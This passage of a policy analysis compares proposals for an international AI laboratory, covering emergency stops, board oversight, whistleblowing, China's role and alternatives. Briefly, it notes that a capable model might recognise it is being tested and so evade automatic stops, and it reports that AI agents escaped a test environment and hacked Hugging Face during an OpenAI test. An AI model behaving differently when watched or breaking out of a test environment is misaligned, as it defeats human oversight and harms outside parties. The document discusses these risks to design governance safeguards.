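| Director, head of safety or any member government | Board | 3 days |
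| Board, by 12 votes | Board, which needs 24 votes to resume | None |

If a reviewer missed the deadline, the run would stay off and the next person or body in the table would take over the review. The director and the head of safety would both have to agree to restart the run, since a director under pressure to produce results might dismiss a warning too easily.

Letting any government stop a run could take up only a modest amount of the laboratory's time. If each of the 35 governments used the power once every five years, there would be seven stops a year. At three days each, the laboratory would lose 21 days a year. A government that wanted to cause trouble could use the power far more often, so the charter might limit each government to one stop a year unless the board had upheld its previous stop.

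Under *Article III* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Executive Council has 24 hours to reach consensus on certain changes. If it doesn't, a majority of those voting decides. The same rule would speed up the board's review of an emergency stop, provided that a failed vote left the run switched off.

Even an hour might be too long. The American plan mentions the possibility, which it calls speculative, that an AI system could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. No committee could respond that quickly. The board could instead agree beforehand which test results would automatically stop a run, and the staff could rehearse what to do next. Automatic stops would still depend on tests, and a capable model might recognise that it was being tested.

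Someone at a site on the host's territory would have to carry out the order, whoever gave it. The laboratory could keep two officers from rival countries on duty at each site and let either cut the power, but require both to restore it. The American plan deals well with the problem of speed for a laboratory under one government. Most of it would transfer to a joint laboratory, though the clear authority at the top would be the hardest part to transfer.

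### When the staff know more than the governors

A board can also lose control without anyone defying it. If the laboratory followed the IAEA model, its director would hire the staff, draft the agenda and report the staff's findings to the board. A director who wanted a project to continue might be able to protect it without lying, by putting an alarming test result in an appendix or postponing discussion of it until the next meeting.

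*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes taking some of these choices away from managers. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is a measure of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The choice of factor matters because it determines how often staff must report. OpenAI's safety framework at the time required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

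Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, the auditors and a risk-monitoring team, so the director could not withhold them. Board members would also have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors. In a joint laboratory this would worry some governments, because a board member could pass secrets to their own government. Technical advisers could examine the most sensitive material inside the building and give every board member the same written findings.

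Access helps board members only if they know what to look for. The American plan cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. It therefore recommends choosing board members for their knowledge of those risks rather than for their general record in machine learning. Diplomats on a joint laboratory's board would need advisers with that knowledge.

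Under the plan, auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each major step, but would have no say in whether to go ahead, because people who make that decision may shade their estimate to fit the choice they prefer. In a joint laboratory, the board should appoint the chief auditor, and the director should not be able to dismiss the auditor or cut the audit budget.

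Researchers who disagreed with their managers would have a formal way to object, modeled on the process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews each case. At the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector could appeal. This is better than a suggestion box because someone has to resolve the dispute. Anonymity may not protect people on a small team, whose colleagues could easily guess who had complained.

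Employees who speak out would be harder to protect from retaliation in a joint laboratory than in an American one. The plan relies on US whistleblower law, and would extend it to anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. But the immunity that protected the laboratory from its host would usually also prevent employees from suing it in the host's courts. The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal hears staff complaints against the IAEA and CERN, and the AI laboratory could also accept its authority. Since a case there can take years, the charter should let the auditor suspend a dismissal while the tribunal considers it.

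Staff who found a danger would need to know whom they could tell. A Chinese researcher who reported it only to Beijing, or an American who reported it only to Washington, could look like a spy and might give that government a head start. The safest rule would probably be to report to the auditor, who would have to inform all the governors at the same time. If the auditor did nothing within a day or two, the researcher could write to all the governors directly.

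The American plan handles this problem better than the other three, although its legal protections would need replacing. Petropoulos and colleagues add a useful safeguard by giving outside experts the right to publish parts of their audits. Neither proposal can guarantee that the staff understand what they have built. As models take over more of the research, they may produce results faster than people can check them. Under the American plan, the board would limit what those models may do without approval, and oversight would have to become closer as the models speed up the work.

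## Would governments join, and what do critics propose instead?

By late 2026 many governments wanted common safety tests for frontier AI, but far fewer backed a joint laboratory. The European governments that did back one wanted it mainly to catch up with American and Chinese companies.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States would be the hardest government to recruit. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. A laboratory with a monopoly would be such a scheme because it would bind American companies. Trump's position leaves more room for a research partnership that places no restrictions on anyone.

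The US government has also started to control who may use the best American models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced the company to withdraw both briefly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A government that hesitates to let foreigners use a model will probably be even more reluctant to let them own a share of its weights.

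China wants an international body, but not necessarily a laboratory. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate rules and help developing countries build their AI industries. Those aims amount to dialogue, standards and research exchange, which a state could support without handing over any of its frontier work. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that the United States and China had held talks by September 21, 2026, but holding talks falls far short of sharing ownership of a laboratory.

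The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration supporting common AI testing in Paris on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to set up a public collection of testing methods. Companies would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Neither the United States nor China was among the first six governments to sign, though the declaration was still open to new signatories.

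Finland and Norway had also led a group of 22 countries that declared at the UN in September that AI must stay under human control. This appears to be the same declaration in which they called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. That week Guterres urged "responsible pacing" of AI, and the French and Finnish presidents, Emmanuel Macron and Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. An inspectorate could do most of what these leaders want without owning any data centres.

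The clearest official support for a joint laboratory comes from Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has called for a "CERN for AI", which Petropoulos and colleagues welcome as a project that could transform Europe's technology industry. Seven countries have launched the European Future AI Lab. Both efforts aim to make Europe more competitive, though, and it is much harder to find a government that wants to hand its own most dangerous research to an international board.

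### What OpenAI now proposes

OpenAI's 2023 post floated a joint project that would absorb many of the leading AI efforts. Under OpenAI's more recent plan, the companies would go on building the models. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) argue that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of the organisation's goals would be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

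The word "ultimately" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. OpenAI expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. An organisation meant to slow that work would need real authority by then, about 15 months after the end of 2026. By comparison, the IAEA's members have been trying to bring one amendment into force for more than 25 years.

OpenAI gave other details before and after that plan. In May 2026 it backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In July Altman described a US-led forum of governments and independent experts that would set standards, assess risks and give members access to the technology if they followed the rules. He named the IAEA, aviation safety and financial standards as models. In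 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, again with the United States in the lead. Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

Offering access in return for compliance is a sensible incentive, similar to the original IAEA bargain. But the forum depends on leadership from a government whose president has rejected international schemes of this kind, and it has no way to enforce its rules. SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. It also reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution want the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

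OpenAI would keep its business under a forum but might lose it to a laboratory with a monopoly, so its preference for a forum is weak evidence that a forum would be safer. Its support for an organisation that could slow frontier development deserves more weight, because a slowdown could cost the company a lot of money.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought would keep the laboratory but limit its founders to the United States and eight other democracies. It argues that this coalition would be easier to set up than a UN-led project, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and could not get stuck in the Security Council. Forethought admits that the coalition would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or even conflict.

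The other main alternatives are an all-American project and regulated private companies. A coalition would restrain the United States more than a national project would, and it could combine its members' resources to build a larger lead over rivals. Forethought thinks a lead would be valuable because it would allow the project to pause. Even a few months might matter if AI had begun to improve itself quickly. The disadvantages of a coalition are more bureaucracy, more people who could leak secrets and, compared with private companies, more power in one place.

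To persuade the United States to share, Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a group first and then bargain with Washington together. They could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold what they make. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that being left out could end their independence.

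This is plausible, but it means the plan works best in a crisis, when governments would have the least time to write a good charter. Washington could make threats too. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and they might not risk it for a few percent of the votes.

Countries outside the coalition that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. The draft treaty would require members to get approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit that MAGIC suggested in 2023.

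The project would put half its computing power in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. It would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. This would stop the United States from taking the model by itself. But six of the eight smaller founders could decrypt the weights over American objections, which Washington would probably refuse to allow.

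### A laboratory shared with China

Goldstein and Salib think that leaving China out would preserve the most dangerous part of the race. A country that expected its rival to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI would have a strong reason to attack first. They propose making sure that both countries get the same advances at the same time.

Arms control is harder for AI than for missiles because governments lose much more by disarming. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools or hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth.

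But AI is easier to share than missiles are. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and the original owner can still use it. The United States and China could therefore each promise to give the other its best model, but either could secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib propose to solve this by merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new laboratory enough money and talent to stay ahead of everyone else. It would train one base model and adapt a version to each country's politics and values.

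The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a shared model would do little to reassure China if the United States could run many times more copies of it. The equal split may be the hardest condition to meet. According to Epoch AI's October 2025 figures, the two countries had about 1,310,000 H100-equivalent chips between them. If the split covered all of them, each side would get 655,000. The United States would have to give up about 424,000, or 39% of its total, when its policy has been to stop China from buying such chips at all.

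The laboratory wouldn't fully remove the temptation to cheat, either. Each government could still run a secret project using what its researchers had learned in the joint laboratory. If most of both countries' chips went into the laboratory, a secret project would struggle to keep up. But inspectors would still have to check how many chips were missing, so the proposal needs them as much as an arms-control treaty does.

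### A partnership without the two leaders

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea have strong research but can't afford to stay at the frontier alone, which leaves them to choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut off the service. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

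Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are only a partial solution, because the most capable ones may become so dangerous that governments stop companies from publishing them. National champions are expensive and duplicate each other's work. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a partnership could give these countries both frontier models and control over them.

| Projected hardware and training costs | 2025 | 2028 |
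|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $20.6 billion |

A dozen rich countries could afford these sums, although a partnership would need several training runs and clusters to keep up. The projections extrapolate from past trends and could be far too low. The memo cites a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of training runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

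The partnership would also need researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The partnership could invite all 87, but the count includes anyone born in Canada or India who has spent a whole career in California, so it doesn't measure how many would come.

The partnership's great advantage over an IAEA-style laboratory is that its founders wouldn't need permission from Washington or Beijing. It might also give them more influence over a later global agreement, because they would have something to contribute. But it would depend on advanced chips, many of them from American companies, and the United States could restrict the supply. It would also add another developer to the race. Abecassis and colleagues hope that its emphasis on safety would attract researchers and push companies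 to copy it, but a partnership struggling to catch up would face the same pressure to cut corners as other developers.

### An allied laboratory with separate inspectors

Belfield proposes dividing the work between two institutions with different members. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor how countries regulate their own companies. The United States, its allies and several large companies would train frontier models together in a separate partnership. Countries that failed to meet the agency's standards could not import the most advanced chips.

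The chip rule gives the agency a source of leverage that the IAEA lacks. Belfield cites a finding that between six and 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment. By contrast, many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. The leverage would last only until China could make comparable chips in large numbers.

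Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme to CERN as a model for the partnership. Allies paid to join the F-35 programme in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and the work. The programme became notorious for delays and rising costs. Allies in the AI partnership would probably not vote. Washington would inform or consult them and then decide, because a voting system could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The allies' main protection would be the right to withdraw.

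Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a private project and an American national one. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and they don't include a UN project or one with China, which Belfield calls "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the military uses of AI and the risk of theft.

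The Manhattan Project suggests that allies should ask for more than consultation. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb, but after the war the United States shut both out of decisions and denied them the bomb. An ally that had handed over its chips and researchers would lose much of its bargaining power, and its right to withdraw might no longer be worth much.

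### Dozens of companies in full view

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends nearly the opposite of a secure laboratory. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

Openness would replace much of a laboratory board's work. Under the arrangement described in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could, to a first approximation, see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher could run. If one government disliked what it saw, it could ask the others to ban it. No country would need a board seat to find out what was going on, and a company could not hide a worrying result from regulators.

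The danger is that outsiders would learn everything too, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before releasing it. Under Plan A, anyone with enough hidden chips could use the newest methods immediately, so the agreement would depend heavily on finding those chips. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down.

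AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation and doesn't expect governments to adopt it. Writing it as a detailed story is still useful, because the group has to say what happens next. Most proposals for a joint laboratory describe the charter but not how the board would handle its first serious dispute.

### A treaty before any laboratory

Some campaigners for an international treaty regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that the label "CERN for AI" covers very different projects. The version governments might actually fund is a European laboratory to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies and pausing work outside the merged project would make a large difference, but the companies and their governments would almost certainly resist. Politicians could spend years on the European laboratory while believing that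 they were getting the merger and the pause.

These campaigners would begin with red lines, a short list of things that no AI developer may do, and then create an inspectorate to check compliance. One candidate is a ban on letting AI improve itself without human control. Governments could agree on the principle first and leave experts to work out the thresholds. Countries took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer, signing a general convention in 1985, adding binding limits in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and tightening them as the science improved.

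Aguirre wants governments to start with national laws, without waiting for a treaty. Every country would license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable if their systems did serious harm, halt the most dangerous kinds of development and exclude companies that broke the rules from its market. A country with many customers could pressure an American company this way even if the United States did nothing.

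Nuclear history only partly supports the treaty-first plan. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the inspectorate came before the most important red line. The early agency had modest powers, but it had trained staff and working procedures when governments were ready to give it a bigger job. The order may matter less than starting with something governments will accept.

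### Must China be a founder?

The proposals disagree about China more sharply than about anything else, and part of that comes from what each institution is for.

| Proposal | China's position at the start | Who trains frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Invited to join, but not a founder | One international project |
| Goldstein and Salib | Equal partner | A joint laboratory that stays ahead of the rest |
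| Abecassis and colleagues | Outside, like the United States | The partnership, alongside existing companies |
| Belfield | Outside the partnership, with agreements later | Eventually, one allied project |
| AI Futures Project | Party to the main deal | Dozens of companies |
| Treaty before laboratory | Needed for global limits | Existing companies, within limits |

An international AI laboratory could start without China if it only pooled resources, but it couldn't maintain a global monopoly or end the AI race without China. The IAEA operated for 27 years before China joined in 1984, although China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. But the agency never claimed to control the weapons programmes of nuclear powers. A laboratory that forbade frontier training everywhere else would need China's consent or a way to coerce it.

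Supporters of a coalition hope that its lead would give it time to be careful. The United States had about 4.7 times as many chips as China in October 2025. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, a country that could spend only 1/4.7 as much would take about 21 months to reach the leader's present level. The real lead would probably be shorter, because the same chip performance gets cheaper over time and China could copy or steal methods. The coalition might be able to pause for a few months and keep its lead, but a pause of several years would need an agreement with China.

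Belfield argues that China would fear a coalition less than an American national project, because it would be hard to plan a surprise attack in secret with so many allies and companies involved. This seems right, but Forethought describes its project as a way for the United States to "entrench its dominance in AI", so including small allies such as New Zealand may not reassure Beijing much.

A jointly owned US–China laboratory looks unlikely given Trump's position in September 2026, and the US would first have to change its restrictions on chips and models. Talks between the two governments show that some agreement may be possible, perhaps on testing or incident reporting. Neither side of the argument has much direct evidence, because nobody has tried to run a frontier AI project with a rival.

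### Does one laboratory spread power or concentrate it?

Merging competing projects would remove the race between them but leave one organisation with the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought wants at least a temporary monopoly, and lists concentration of power among its main worries about its own proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

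Competition might not prevent a monopoly for long. AI Futures Project warns that even if companies make their AI obedient, one person or a tiny group could control the only superintelligent systems for some months. Several companies can therefore be racing towards a monopoly that none of them has yet. On this view, the choice is between a monopoly with rules written in advance and one controlled by whoever gets there first. Plan A is meant to avoid both by letting many companies advance together.

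The number of laboratories may matter less than the number of people who must agree before anyone can use the AI. Five companies, each dominated by one executive, could be more dangerous than one laboratory with nine independent key holders.

Forethought uses a similar argument for coalitions. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a majority of the founders is much less likely to want it than any one leader is. To illustrate, suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of having such ambitions, independently of the others. The chance that at least five of them do is

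C(9, 5) × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + C(9, 6) × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + … ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,100. That is more than 100 times safer than trusting a single leader. The calculation assumes that each founder has one vote, however. Under Forethought's plan the United States can decide ordinary questions alone, so for those questions the risk goes back to 10%. The protection depends on the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to major decisions, and on a good definition of "major".

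Altman and Pachocki also prefer to distribute power widely, by giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. This access is valuable, but customers don't control the company that trains the model or decide when it cuts them off. Board seats, keys and kill switches give people a more direct say, as long as the holders don't need the host government's permission to use them.

There is very little evidence about how these arrangements would work under pressure. Several governments backed CERN and Intelsat, and neither became a tool of dictatorship, but membership didn't offer anything like control over superintelligence.

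### Is research or enforcement in shorter supply?

A laboratory makes most sense if no one knows how to make powerful AI safe, and an inspectorate if developers know of useful precautions but don't take them. The evidence suggests that both are true, though for different systems.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. The UN's independent scientific panel on AI later warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre. The agents reached another company's systems, so the test environment can't have been fully cut off from outside networks. Isolating dangerous experiments is an old idea, so a rule requiring it and an inspector to check compliance might have prevented this incident without new science.

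More capable systems could defeat precautions that work today. Altman and Pachocki call alignment, the task of making AI pursue the goals people intend, "itself a hard research problem". Inspectors cannot require a company to use a method that does not exist, so they could only stop the work until someone invented one. Enforcement would therefore give researchers more time, and how much safer that made AI would depend on their research.

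Companies, universities and government institutes already study AI safety, and the Paris signatories have agreed to share testing methods, so not all of the research has to happen in a joint laboratory. A joint laboratory would be most useful for experiments on models too dangerous or too expensive for those institutions to handle.

Inspectors also need to understand what they are looking at, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report recognised. An AI inspectorate could therefore start with a modest laboratory of its own to test other people's models and study how those models might evade controls. This would cost far less than a project to train the most powerful model in the world, and governments unwilling to share their best AI might still agree to pay for the laboratory.
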